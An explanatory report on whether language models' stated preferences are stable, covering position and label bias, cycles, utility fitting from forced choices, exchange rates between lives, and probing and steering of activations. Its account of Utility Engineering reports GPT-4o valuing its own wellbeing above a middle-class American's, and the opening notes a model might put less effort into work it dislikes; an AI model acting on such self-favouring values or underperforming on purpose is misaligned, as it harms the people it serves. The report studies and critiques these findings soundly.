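# Stated preferences in language models: their stability, and what changing internal activations shows about them

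## What a preference is in a language model, and how activations are read and changed

A language model is a program that continues text one fragment at a time, and most people encounter one as a chat assistant. When asked which of two tasks, outcomes or gambles it prefers, the assistant usually picks one. Researchers have begun to collect many of these answers, partly because a model that favours some kinds of work may put less effort into others, and partly because claims about the welfare of AI systems rely on what those systems prefer. It is unclear what the answers show, since a model may choose differently when someone rewords the question, and its answers may not reliably predict what it does later.

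Asking a model once which of two tasks it prefers can't show whether it chose the task or the letter labelling it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tell a model that it will get one of two tasks and ask beforehand which it would prefer. Suppose task A is to write a listing for a house, task B is to write a statistical summary, and the model answers A. The experimenter then swaps the descriptions, so that the summary comes first under the letter A, and asks again in a new conversation. If the model now answers B, it has picked the house listing both times. If it answers A again, it has picked the same letter both times but a different task each time.

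Picking a task by its position is not rare. Wang and colleagues found that on occupational tasks of this kind, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, favoured whichever task came first by about 257 to 1.

### Stated preference and enacted choice

A *stated preference* here is the answer a model gives when asked which of several options it prefers. This includes answers to forced choices between hypothetical outcomes. For example, in *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between saving a child from terminal illness and saving an OpenAI model's weights from deletion, and allowed only the reply A or B.

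An *enacted choice* is one that has a consequence inside the test, such as which task a model completes or how many cards it turns over in a gambling game. In tests by Wang and colleagues, models wrote a letter on the first line to choose a task and then had to do it, so choosing eighty temperatures over forty meant converting eighty. The occupational tasks are a borderline case, because the experimenters cut the work off after 300 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) to save money. The models were not told this before they chose, so the choice still counts as enacted.

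The phrase "revealed preference" is more confusing than either of these because papers use it differently. Economists use it for what people's choices show, rather than what people say they prefer. Mazeika and colleagues say their method elicits stated preferences, but in an appendix they call the same hypothetical answers revealed. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) uses "stated" for answers to general questions of principle and "revealed" for decisions in concrete, detailed scenarios, such as a runaway trolley that the model supposedly controls. Wang and colleagues object that these scenarios are still hypothetical and that the model had no good reason to think its choice was real. This objection seems right. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) uses "revealed" for the model's choices of which tasks to complete. In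 this report, a hypothetical choice counts as a stated preference however vivid the scenario, and "revealed" appears only where an author uses it.

Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) mean only that a model behaves as if it had one or more rankings. The word implies nothing about feeling in any of the work discussed here.

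### Stable under which change?

A preference is *stable* if it stays the same under changes that should not matter. The term means little unless the writer names the change, because a model's preference can stay the same under one change but not another.

The easiest way to test whether a stated preference is stable is to ask the same question again. Models usually draw their replies at random from a set of probabilities, so even this can produce different answers. Swapping the order of the options is a harder test, and answers that look almost fixed on the first test can change on the second. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) shows this with judgements about political statements, not a chatbot's tastes. It tested Jev, a model that returns a choice together with a probability. Jev chose the same statement in 98.6 per cent of 493 repeated requests, but when the researchers reversed the order of the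 two statements, its choice changed in 8.8 per cent of pairs in one study and 8.5 per cent in another.

Swapping the order of two options doesn't show whether a model that keeps answering A favours the letter or the first position, because A normally labels the first option. To separate the two, an experimenter has to change the labels, for example by calling the first option B or by naming the options Red and Blue. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a bias towards the letter A across 43 models that persisted after researchers randomised the order of the options. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether a preference is stable when the order changes and when the labels change.

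One way to test whether a model's choice is stable is to reword the question without changing its meaning. Another is to surround the question with unrelated material, as Mazeika and colleagues did by placing their questions after long logs of software repair. A third, which is easy to overlook, is to ask the question in another language. Wang and colleagues tested twenty models in English only and list that among their limitations.

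A persona is the character a model speaks as. Training produces a default persona, the Assistant. Mazeika and colleagues told a model to be different politicians and measured the correlation between the resulting preferences, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.98 between the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and 0.13 between Sanders and Donald Trump. It would be strange to call it a defect that preferences change with the persona, since the model was told to choose as a different person. Changing the persona changes whose preferences an experiment measures, which is a separate issue from whether the measurement is reliable.

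### Completeness, transitivity and a cycle

The tests so far compare one choice with itself, but decision theorists also place requirements on whole sets of choices. *Completeness* requires that, for any two options, the chooser prefers the first, prefers the second, or is indifferent. *Transitivity* requires that a chooser who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. When both hold, the preferences form a single ranking of the options. Cailloux and Destercke (2018), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, observe that work on people and on artificial agents often assumes both, and they review reasons for dropping the assumption.

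Forced choice is a poor test of completeness because it allows no reply that would expose a gap in the respondent's preferences. A respondent who is torn or does not care must still pick an option. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) examines how this affects an estimate of the respondent's priorities. If torn respondents in effect toss a fair coin, their answers do not bias the estimate. Other rules for answering when torn, such as "when in doubt, answer A", distort it in ways that depend on the rule.

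Transitivity is easier to test. Chawla and colleagues gave models dilemmas in which a runaway car must hit one of two people. One of the models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. These choices form a *cycle*, meaning no ranking of the three by who should be hit first fits them all. Whoever is ranked first, the model spared that person in one of the dilemmas and sacrificed someone else.

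A model's answers vary between draws, so a few cycles will appear by chance. Chawla and colleagues therefore tested a version of transitivity that applies to percentages. If a model picks x over y in 70 per cent of draws and y over z in 80 per cent, it should pick x over z in at least 80 per cent. Across seven open models, the percentages fell short of the required level by more than noise around a single ranking could explain, even when the researchers looked at one wording and one option order at a time.

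Chawla and colleagues suggest that several consistent rankings may underlie a model's answers. An example from Cailloux and Destercke shows how this could produce a cycle. Three options are scored on three criteria as (2, 0, 1), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2). Each criterion ranks the options consistently, but a chooser who takes whichever option wins on more criteria will prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. If Chawla and colleagues are right, a cycle is only weak evidence that a model has no preferences, and stronger evidence that no single ranking underlies its answers.

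Position bias can also produce cycles. If a model always takes the first option, and an experimenter asks about each of three pairs once with the options in random order, two of the eight possible outcomes form a cycle. A model with no preference about the content will therefore look intransitive a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues argue that the source of the cycles does not matter, because a chooser with cycles is incoherent either way. That is fair if the concern is whether someone could exploit the model, but the source matters a good deal if the question is whether the model values anything.

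### A steady answer can be an artefact

The model that always picks the first option would pass a test of repeated sampling, because its answer never changes. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) reports a similar real case from a test of social bias. A decision model called Laya answered A with probability 0.83 when A stood for "poor people" and 0.84 when A stood for "rich people". Anyone who recorded only the letters would report a steady model, even though the group it chose had reversed.

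Passing the swap test can also be misleading. The same comparison includes a model, Von, whose answers never flipped because it was designed to score the options without regard to their order. That stability comes from Von's architecture, so it isn't evidence of whether Von has a consistent view of poor people.

Mazeika and colleagues interpret the letter habit more charitably, as a strategy for expressing indifference. When OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between "$3,000" and "a car", it answered A whichever option was labeled A. But it chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both orders. So the content of the options affected its answers, and the letter decided only when the model valued the two options about equally. The researchers average over both orders, which turns "always A" into an even split, and report that models of the preferences then predict unseen answers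 better.

The averaging is sound practice, but the evidence doesn't establish that choosing A is a strategy for expressing neutrality. A fixed, meaningless bias towards A would also decide the choice whenever the difference in content was smaller than the bias, and it would also make averaged data easier to fit. A strong enough bias would outweigh larger differences too. The 257-to-1 figure for Llama 3.3 70B is hard to interpret as neutrality.

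### Activations and the residual stream

Answers alone don't show which of these readings is correct, which is one reason researchers look at the computation that produces the answer. As a model processes a prompt, it holds a list of numbers for each token, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an adjustment to the list, partly from the lists of other tokens, and adds it. These numbers are the model's *activations*, and the running total that every layer uses and adds to is the *residual stream*. In Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, each list has 5,376 entries. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token, including A and B.

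The list for a word depends on the words around it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the example of the reply "Not too bad actually", in which "bad" on its own would suggest the wrong sentiment. By the end of a prompt, the activations can therefore contain information about the whole situation, possibly including which option the model is about to pick.

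A list of 5,376 numbers defines a point in a space with 5,376 dimensions. A *direction* is an arrow in that space, and researchers provisionally assume that some property of the text, or of the model's state, varies along it. They have found such directions for truthfulness, refusal and sentiment. Braun suspects that where the method fails, the property does not vary along a straight line.

### Two ways to find a direction

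The simpler way is *difference in means*. Collect activations h from prompts where some condition X holds and from prompts where it does not, and subtract the averages:

v = mean(h given X) − mean(h given not X)

The vector v also includes any other consistent difference between the two sets of prompts. If the preferred task is always in slot A, for example, v mixes "preferred" with "first". The choice of prompts affects v even when they are designed more carefully. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt, and the vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. This gives some reason to doubt that each behaviour has a single direction.

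The other way is to train a *linear probe*, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, w·h + b. Training adjusts w and b until the sum predicts a property of interest, such as an option's utility, a number that summarises how often the model picks that option over others. The weights w then serve as the direction. They can differ from the difference in means, because training can give less weight to activations that vary a lot for unrelated reasons.

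A two-dimensional example illustrates both. Suppose two tasks that a model tends to choose give the activations (5, 5) and (3, 7), and two that it tends to reject give (2, 1) and (0, 3). The averages are (4, 6) and (1, 2), and their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8). A probe with these weights and b = −4.7 scores the chosen tasks at 2.3 and 2.7 and the rejected ones at −2.7 and −2.3, so the sign of the score separates the two groups.

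### Pushing along a direction and removing it

*Steering* adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

h′ = h + c·v

*Ablation* takes out whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. For a unit vector v,

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Take the rejected task at (2, 1). Its component along v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

| Intervention | New activation | Component along v |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 |
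| Steering with c = 5 | (5, 5) | 7 |
| Ablation of v | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Push of length 5 along (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to v | (6, −2) | 2 |

Steering has moved the rejected task's activation exactly onto that of one of the chosen tasks. In the last row, the activation moves just as far, but its component along v stays the same. This illustrates the *random-direction control*. Any large enough change to the activations may disrupt a model's output, so the experimenter repeats the intervention with a random vector of equal length and credits v only with the effect beyond what that vector produces. In two dimensions a random vector would often point partly along v, but in 5,376 dimensions its component along v is typically only about 1.4 per cent of its length.

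Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma-3-27B with the weights of a preference probe, and a random direction of the same size had no effect on the model's choices. This rules out the explanation that any disturbance of that size would change them. But a random direction in so large a space usually has no meaning, and a direction that represents "agree" or "pay attention to this" might change choices as well as one that represents "prefer". Ruling out those explanations requires a comparison with other meaningful directions.

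### What each method can show

A successful probe shows that information about the property is available in the activations, but a probe with many weights can fit its training data even without such information. Gilg and colleagues fitted a probe with 5,376 weights on 4,000 tasks. Without a limit on the size of the weights, such a probe could match any 4,000 numbers, even random ones. Researchers therefore use a *held-out test*, which scores the probe on tasks left out of training. The probe's predictions correlated with the model's measured preferences at about 0.87 on new tasks of familiar kinds, and at 0.83 when the researchers trained it on all topics but one and tested it on the missing topic.

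When Gilg and colleagues removed the first direction and trained a new probe on what was left, it predicted preferences almost as well on familiar topics but failed badly on the harder test, which used unfamiliar ones. The new probe had learned patterns specific to particular topics. Even a probe that passes the harder test may be detecting what a task is rather than how the model rates it.

A model doesn't necessarily use the information that a probe can find in its activations. On Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger open model from Alibaba, the probe predicted held-out preferences slightly better than on Gemma (0.95 against 0.87). But steering shifted the probability of choosing the steered task by only 0.06 on Qwen, compared with 0.94 on Gemma. The Qwen trial was a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

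When steering works, it shows that changing the activations is enough to change the output, but not that the model ordinarily makes its choices through the same process. A large change can move activations into regions that normal text never reaches, and Braun reviews evidence that strong steering degrades the writing. In the studies Braun surveys, vectors that worked on average had no effect on some prompts and the opposite of the intended effect on others.

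Ablation tests whether a model's output depends on a component by removing it. If this changes the model's choices more than removing random components does, later parts of the model were relying on that component. A null result is harder to interpret, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Gilg and colleagues removed their direction from every token's activations and found that Gemma made the same choice as before in about 98 to 99 per cent of pairs. Removing random directions changed more choices, with agreement between 75 and 96 per cent. They suggest that the computation behind a choice is spread over many directions. They also say that removing any one of 5,376 dimensions may be too small a change to matter, but the effect of removing random directions counts against this explanation.

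The slot problem from the opening exchange also arises in research on a model's activations. Gilg and colleagues ran a pair of tasks in one order, copied the activations at the marker that closes the user's turn, and pasted them into a run with the tasks reversed. With nothing else changed, the model's choice flipped in about 84 per cent of cases. Renaming the tasks from A and B to 1 and 2 lowered that only to about 75 per cent, so the effect depended little on the letters. But when the researchers replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, about 31 per cent of choices still flipped, so the activations partly encoded which position to choose, regardless of the task there.

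## Turning forced choices into a scale of utilities

A probe that predicts preferences needs a number to predict for each option, but a forced choice only shows which of two options a model picked. In *Utility Engineering* (February 2025, with a revised version at NeurIPS later that year), Mazeika and colleagues turned thousands of these choices into a single scale of utilities. Many later studies use this method, including Gilg and colleagues' search for a preference direction in Gemma, so flaws in the scale also affect what later probes learn to predict.

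### The outcomes and the question

The researchers assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some outcomes happen to "you", such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's or spending three hours on an infographic about the history of mathematics. Others happen to the world, such as an asteroid causing global devastation, poverty falling by 10 per cent or Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. In each prompt, the researchers present two of these as observations about the world, ask "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allow only the reply A or B.

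Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and Mazeika and colleagues asked each model about 8,965 of them, or roughly 7 per cent. They started with a random selection in which each outcome was compared with two others, and fitted provisional utilities to the answers. They then added pairs in batches, choosing outcomes that had close estimated utilities and had appeared in few comparisons, and refitted the utilities after each batch. Close pairs are the most useful to ask about because a model's choice is easy to predict when the utilities are far apart. For each pair, the researchers collected ten replies with the outcomes in each order, or about 179,000 replies per model.

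*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) used only 144 scenarios, so it could ask about all 10,296 pairs ten times each.

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open models and five proprietary ones: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and Grok 2 from xAI. The open models ranged from half a billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The newest models date from December 2024, so the results come from systems several generations behind those of late 2026.

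### From choice rates to utilities

Suppose a model picks outcome i over outcome j in 70 per cent of draws. The *Thurstonian model*, which comes from psychology, explains this by supposing that the value of each outcome fluctuates. Whenever the question comes up, outcome i takes a random value from a bell curve with centre μi and spread σi, outcome j does the same with its own curve, and the respondent picks whichever value is higher. The chance of picking i is then

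P(i over j) = Φ((μi − μj) / √(σi² + σj²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The centre μ is the outcome's utility.

If both variances (σi² and σj²) are 1, the denominator is √2, or about 1.414. Seventy per cent of a standard bell curve lies below 0.524, so the utility gap is 0.524 × 1.414, or about 0.74. Other choice rates convert in the same way:

| How often the model picks i over j | Utility gap |
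|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 0.74 |
| 90% | 1.81 |
| 99% | 3.29 |

The scale is testable because the gaps have to add up. If the model picks i over j in 70 per cent of draws, and j over k equally often, the gap between i and k must be 1.48, and the model should pick i over k in about 85 per cent of draws. The fitting procedure searches for the 500 centres and 500 variances that best reproduce all the observed rates at once. If the choices formed many cycles, no set of numbers would fit them well.

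Because each outcome has its own variance, some outcomes can produce less decisive choices than others. If σj were 3 instead of 1, a gap of 0.74 would correspond to a choice rate of only 59 per cent. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which applies the method to a different set of 500 items, fixes every σ at 1. This halves the number of values to fit, but inconsistent choices between two items can then only be interpreted as a small gap in utility.

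The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 5 to every utility changes no prediction, so a utility of 2 shows only that a model ranks an outcome above those with lower utilities, not that it likes the outcome. Comparing utilities between models is harder still because, as Mazeika and colleagues point out, the prompt does not describe the rest of the world. A model that believes cancer has already been cured may give a low utility to news of a cure.

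### Coherence and model scale

To test the fit, the researchers used randomly chosen pairs that they had left out of the fitting. They checked whether the outcome with the higher utility was also the one that the model picked more often. For GPT-4o this was true of 92.0 per cent of pairs. The revised paper adds a comparison with a simulated respondent that answers A or B by flipping a coin:

| Measure | Coin flips | GPT-4o |
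|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs where the utilities predict the more frequent choice | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Average share of replies going to the more frequent choice | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Share of sampled triples that form a cycle | 33% | 2.5% |

The cycle rates here are converted from the logarithms that Mazeika and colleagues published. The 58.7 per cent in the coin column is what chance should produce, because twenty flips rarely split exactly ten and ten. Coin flips should form a cycle 25 per cent of the time rather than the 33 per cent given here, and the paper does not describe how it counts cycles in enough detail to explain the difference. It also puts the rate below 1 per cent for the largest models, although its figure for GPT-4o works out at 2.5 per cent. Even at that rate, GPT-4o's choices were clearly far from random.

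Coherence also increased with what the paper calls scale, which its graphs measure by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, rather than by number of parameters. Across the models, the MMLU score correlated at 0.76 with how well the utilities fitted, at 0.87 with how decisive the choices were, and at −0.79 with the logarithm of the cycle rate.

The paper doesn't rule out a less interesting explanation for these correlations. MMLU is also multiple choice, so a small model that ignores the content and keeps answering A would score badly on it, and its preferences would look incoherent too. Part of the trend may therefore show that better models are better at answering questions with lettered options, rather than that they have acquired values smaller models lack.

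The researchers also tested whether the utilities follow decision theory when outcomes are uncertain. The utility of a gamble with equal chances of $100 and $0 should lie halfway between the utilities of $100 and $0. The error in such predictions was smaller for models with higher exam scores, with a correlation of −0.87. The researchers also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest utility. For the largest models, it was more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that models use their utilities to guide decisions. But the models only say which painting they would save, so the test compares one stated preference with another.

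Later work has mostly confirmed that the method produces orderly scales. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* repeated the paired choices on more recent models and again found coherent preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) checked whether saving more members of the same religion, species or country always received a higher utility. Across 21 combinations of model and topic, the average rank correlation between the number saved and the utility was 0.9998. This result supports the fitting procedure but is weaker evidence about values, since a model that always picked the larger number would also pass.

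Chawla and colleagues found that no single ranking explains the choice percentages of seven open models. Their finding is compatible with these results because their test is stricter. Suppose a model picks x over y in 70 per cent of draws, y over z in 80 per cent and x over z in only 60 per cent. The ranking x, y, z correctly predicts the more frequent choice in all three pairs, but their rule requires the model to pick x over z in at least 80 per cent of draws. A fit of 92 per cent therefore shows that a scale of utilities summarises well which option a model usually picks, but not that the model uses a single scale when it chooses.

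### Exchange rates between lives

The results that drew most attention put lives on the scale. The researchers offered GPT-4o different numbers N of some good X, such as lives from a particular country, and fitted a curve to the utilities:

UX(N) = aX ln(N) + bX

The logarithm means that each doubling of N adds the same amount of utility. The slope aX measures how strongly the model responds to quantity, and bX is the utility of a single unit. An *exchange rate* is the number of units of one good that has the same utility as one unit of another.

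By this measure, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives from the United States for one from Japan, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. Of the eleven countries compared, it valued lives from Nigeria most and lives from the United States least. The researchers also compared individuals' wellbeing in quality-adjusted life years, a health economics unit that combines length and quality of life. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some people. The researchers add that GPT-4o may deny ranking one country's lives above another's if asked directly. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates Updated* singled out the country comparison as especially striking and examined how models trade off lives between groups.

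The exchange rates are calculated from the fitted curves; GPT-4o was never asked whether to sacrifice ten Americans. A modest preference can produce a large rate. Suppose a model picks one life from country J over one from country K in 70 per cent of draws, a utility gap of 0.74. If the slope for both countries is 1, one life from J has the same utility as e^0.74, or about 2.1, lives from K. If the slope is 0.32, the number is e^(0.74/0.32), or about 10. The preference between two single lives is the same in both cases, and the second rate is larger only because utility rises more slowly with the number of people saved.

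A rate of ten to one can therefore reflect a strong preference between nationalities or a weak response to quantity. The researchers dropped any individual or group whose curve fit the data poorly, but this doesn't rule out a weak response to quantity, because a flat curve can fit very well.

The wording allows other readings too. The model is asked which of two states of the world it would prefer, but is not told that the people in one option die if it picks the other. The charge of selfishness also depends on GPT-4o taking "you" to mean an AI. In the general set of outcomes, "you" can receive a horse or a furnished apartment in New York, which suggests that "you" is a human.

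The exchange rates show that nationality and religion systematically affected GPT-4o's answers, which developers should want to know. But the rates are weak evidence of how GPT-4o would allocate medicine or money if it had to.

### Reading utilities from activations

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for the utilities inside the models. They gave each model the text of a single outcome, recorded its activations, and trained linear probes to predict the centre and variance of that outcome's utility. They used these predicted utilities to predict the model's choices. For Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy on test data stayed near chance even at the best layer. It was higher for Llama 3.1 8B, and for Llama 3.3 70B it approached the accuracy of the utilities fitted directly to the choices. Error also fell from earlier to later layers. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems are "emergent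 internal representations", not only patterns in the answers.

It is less clear what information the probes use. Most writers describe a fall in poverty as good and an asteroid strike as bad, and a model that has learned this will separate the two outcomes in its activations whether or not it favours either. A probe trained on utilities could be detecting that knowledge rather than a preference. Larger models tend to represent most properties of a text better, so the improvement with size doesn't show which of the two the probes detect. The paper reports no comparison probe for a descriptive property, such as how pleasant a typical reader would find the outcome.

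The researchers also found that the higher models scored on MMLU, the more similar their utilities were, even across companies, which makes this concern more serious. They suspect that overlapping training text is the cause. If so, the shared scale may partly reflect how people write about good and bad news.

The researchers did not steer the models along the directions their probes found, so they have no evidence that the models use those directions to choose. Instead, they changed the utilities by further training. For each question, they simulated a citizens' assembly by having Llama 3.3 70B vote as six people with profiles from the US census. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,196 questions to match the votes. This raised its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

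The training directly adjusted the probabilities of the replies A and B, so a change in those replies is not surprising. The open questions, which the model answers in free text, are a better test of whether anything deeper changed. The model named the option with the highest utility 36.6 per cent of the time before training and 30.0 per cent afterwards. Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that the model still uses its utilities, though for a model of this size the link between utilities and open answers was already weak before training.

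### Robustness tests on two models

The paper checks whether the utilities survive five kinds of change, but only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Mazeika and colleagues made these changes to the questions:

- **Language:** they translated the questions and outcomes from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish.
- **Syntax:** they altered capitals, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors.
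- **Framing:** they reworded the question, for example from which option the model prefers to which choice it would select.
- **Labels:** they replaced A and B with pairs such as Red and Blue, Alpha and Beta, or 1 and 2.
- **Context:** they placed the question after logs of software repair.

After each change, they refitted the utilities and correlated them with those from the other versions. They describe the correlations as high throughout, with random utilities as a baseline. The correlations also stayed above 0.99 when they varied the temperature, which controls how much a model's replies differ from draw to draw. In the software logs, they tracked the utilities of seven outcomes at ten points in the text and found little drift.

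This is good evidence that the broad ranking in these two models does not depend on a particular wording. It does not cover the other 21 models, including Llama 3.3 70B, which showed an extreme position bias in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

A high correlation can also hide the changes that matter most. Suppose four outcomes have utilities of −3, 0, 0.2 and 3, and rewording the question swaps the middle two. The model has reversed a preference, but the correlation between the two lists is 0.998 because the extreme outcomes dominate it. Halving every utility would leave the correlation at 1 but lower a choice rate of 70 per cent to about 60 per cent. The exchange rates depend on differences between similar outcomes, such as saving people from one country or another, and the paper does not report these rates for the alternative wordings.

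### What averaging over orders hides

The order of the options is missing from the list of robustness tests. The method combines the replies from both orders into one rate before fitting any utilities. Two models that behave quite differently can then receive the same utilities:

| Model | Picks X when X is first | Picks X when X is second | Average | Utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive to order | 90% | 50% | 70% | 0.74 |
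| Stable under order | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.74 |

In both cases the fitting procedure receives 14 choices of X out of 20, but only the stable model prefers X in both orders. The order-sensitive model prefers X when X comes first and has no preference when X comes second. A more extreme model could pick X every time X came first and 40 per cent of the time X came second. That model would usually choose whichever option came first, and its utility gap would still be 0.74.

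A small addition to the formula would tell these models apart. Let β be a bonus for being listed first, and keep both variances at 1:

P(X over Y) = Φ((μX − μY ± β) / √2)

The sign is plus when X is first and minus when it is second. For the order-sensitive model, the gap and the bonus must sum to 1.81 to give the 90 per cent rate, and they must be equal to give the 50 per cent rate. Both are therefore about 0.91, so position affects this model's choices as much as the difference between X and Y does. For the stable model, the gap is 0.74 and the bonus is zero.

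Mazeika and colleagues defend averaging by arguing that a model expresses indifference by choosing a fixed letter. In pairs where neither outcome received 70 per cent of the replies, GPT-4o tended to answer A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. In the revised paper, they go further and say that only the fit of the utilities after averaging matters.

That standard is too weak for judging stability. The rates on held-out pairs are also averaged over both orders, so the two models in the table would score equally on it. Averaging cancels out the effect of position, which makes it a reasonable way to estimate what a model prefers. Testing whether the preference holds when the order changes requires a separate rate for each order, which the same 20 replies already provide.

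### Does a forced choice create the preference?

In a forced choice, a model has to name one option even if it would otherwise decline to choose or call the two equal. The fitting procedure then gives both options a utility as if the model had ranked them. Mazeika and colleagues treat the growing decisiveness of larger models as a sign that their preferences are becoming complete, even though a forced choice cannot show when a model has no preference between two options.

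The objection is strongest for the exchange rates. If GPT-4o denies ranking lives by nationality when asked directly, a critic can say that the denial is its position and that the ranking exists only because the prompt required an answer. Mazeika and colleagues take the opposite view, that many forced choices together reveal values that don't show up in answers to direct questions. Training shapes both kinds of answer, so neither is obviously the genuine one.

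One reply to the objection is that experiments on people also use forced choices, and that averaging over both orders of the options gives them equal utilities when the respondent is indifferent. Another is that if models were inventing their answers on the spot, the answers should not fit a common scale, just as the coin-flipping respondent's random answers fit one badly.

The first part deals well with indifference, but not with a respondent who cannot compare two options, because the scale records that as a tie too. A small improvement to one option can separate the two cases. If GPT-4o valued $3,000 and a car equally, it should choose $3,100 over the car. If it had no way of weighing money against cars, it might be just as undecided at $3,100. Mazeika and colleagues report results for $1,000 and $10,000, which are too far from $3,000 to show which case applies.

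The argument from coherence shows that a model's answers follow a regular pattern, but the pattern may exist only because the model has to answer. Someone with no preference among paintings who has to choose between pairs of them might always pick the larger one. Their choices would fit a scale of utilities perfectly, but the scale would measure the size of the paintings rather than how much the person liked them.

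Later studies differ in how they handle cases where a model doesn't choose. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* counts any reply without a readable choice as half a vote for each option. A model that picked X in 40 per cent of draws and refused in the other 60 per cent would get a rate of 70 per cent for X, and the same gap of 0.74 as the two models in the table above.

Another approach is to let the model refuse. *do llms have stable preferences* used two formats, one that let the model decline both tasks and one that forced it to choose. Forcing a choice gave more comparisons between tasks the model disliked, but risked biasing its answers. The study used ten tasks from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 and added an option to end the conversation. That option gives the scale a reference point that the 500 outcomes lack. If a model ranks a task below ending the conversation, it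 has chosen to avoid the task, whereas a low utility in the original method may only mean that the model preferred the alternatives.

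## How far wording, order and format change the answers

Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives from different countries and allowed it to answer only A or B. Its answers implied that some nationalities were worth more than others. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave the same model similar comparisons but also allowed it to answer "No preference", which it did every time.

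### A neutral option and the ranking of countries

The new experiment used the same eleven countries. Each question asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between saving one person from one country and one person from another. One scale had five points, with "No preference" in the middle, and the other left out the middle point, so the model had to lean one way. The researchers asked about every pair in both orders, three times each, which gave 330 replies per scale. Every country got the same average score on the five-point scale, but the countries formed a ranking again on the four-point scale.

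Khan and colleagues conclude that the forced format largely creates the ranking. They are right that nobody should report it as GPT-4o's settled view of whose life matters more. But the forced answers probably weren't just noise. Chance alone would make averages of 60 replies per country differ a little, but Mazeika and colleagues also found differences between countries, using another method and far more replies. The evidence fits a model that calls the lives equal when allowed to, but has a slight preference that determines its answer when that option is removed.

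GPT-4o might also treat "No preference" as the safe reply to any sensitive comparison. Another experiment in the same paper partly addresses this. Five models compared job application letters on a scale with the same middle point, and their ratings spread widely, so models don't always choose the middle. But lives and nationalities are a more sensitive subject than letters, and every question about lives compared one life with one other. A tie there doesn't show whether utility rises equally fast with the number of people saved from each country, which also affects the exchange rates. Asking about two lives against one, or a hundred against one, would show when GPT-4o stops giving the neutral answer.

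### Format effects against the differences being measured

The country comparison was a case study in Khan and colleagues' larger critique of surveys that measure which culture a model's opinions resemble. They identify three assumptions behind these surveys: that a model's answers are stable across formats, that agreement with a country on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that a prompt can make a model answer like a typical person from a given country. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

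To test stability, researchers took 180 questions from international opinion polls, such as how important religion is in your life, each with four possible answers. They changed whether the list ran from "Very important" down or from "Not at all important" up, and whether the model had to reply with a number or with the text of its answer. When the answers were converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts were often larger than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114.

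On a four-point question, neighbouring answers are a third of the range apart, so an average shift of 0.114 can result from about one answer in three moving one step in the same direction. A model could shift that much and still express broadly similar opinions. But countries also differ from each other by about this much, so a claim that a model's answers resemble Germany's more than Brazil's could depend on which end of the scale comes first.

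Khan and colleagues tested other changes of format with job application letters. GPT-4o rewrote real letters into contrasting pairs, such as one with an individualist tone and one with a collectivist tone, and the five models rated 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. Khan and colleagues call this an implicit test of preferences, but the ratings are stated preferences in the sense used here because nobody is hired as a result.

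| Change to the question | Smallest effect across dimensions | Largest effect | Dimension with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating letters one at a time instead of comparing them | 0.025 | 0.168 | Indulgence or restraint |
| Using a scale of 4, 5 or 6 points | 0.031 | 0.088 | Indulgence or restraint |
| Answering as a hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 0.064 | 0.367 | Long-term or short-term orientation |
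| Asking for reasons as well as a rating | 0.015 | 0.770 | Long-term or short-term orientation |

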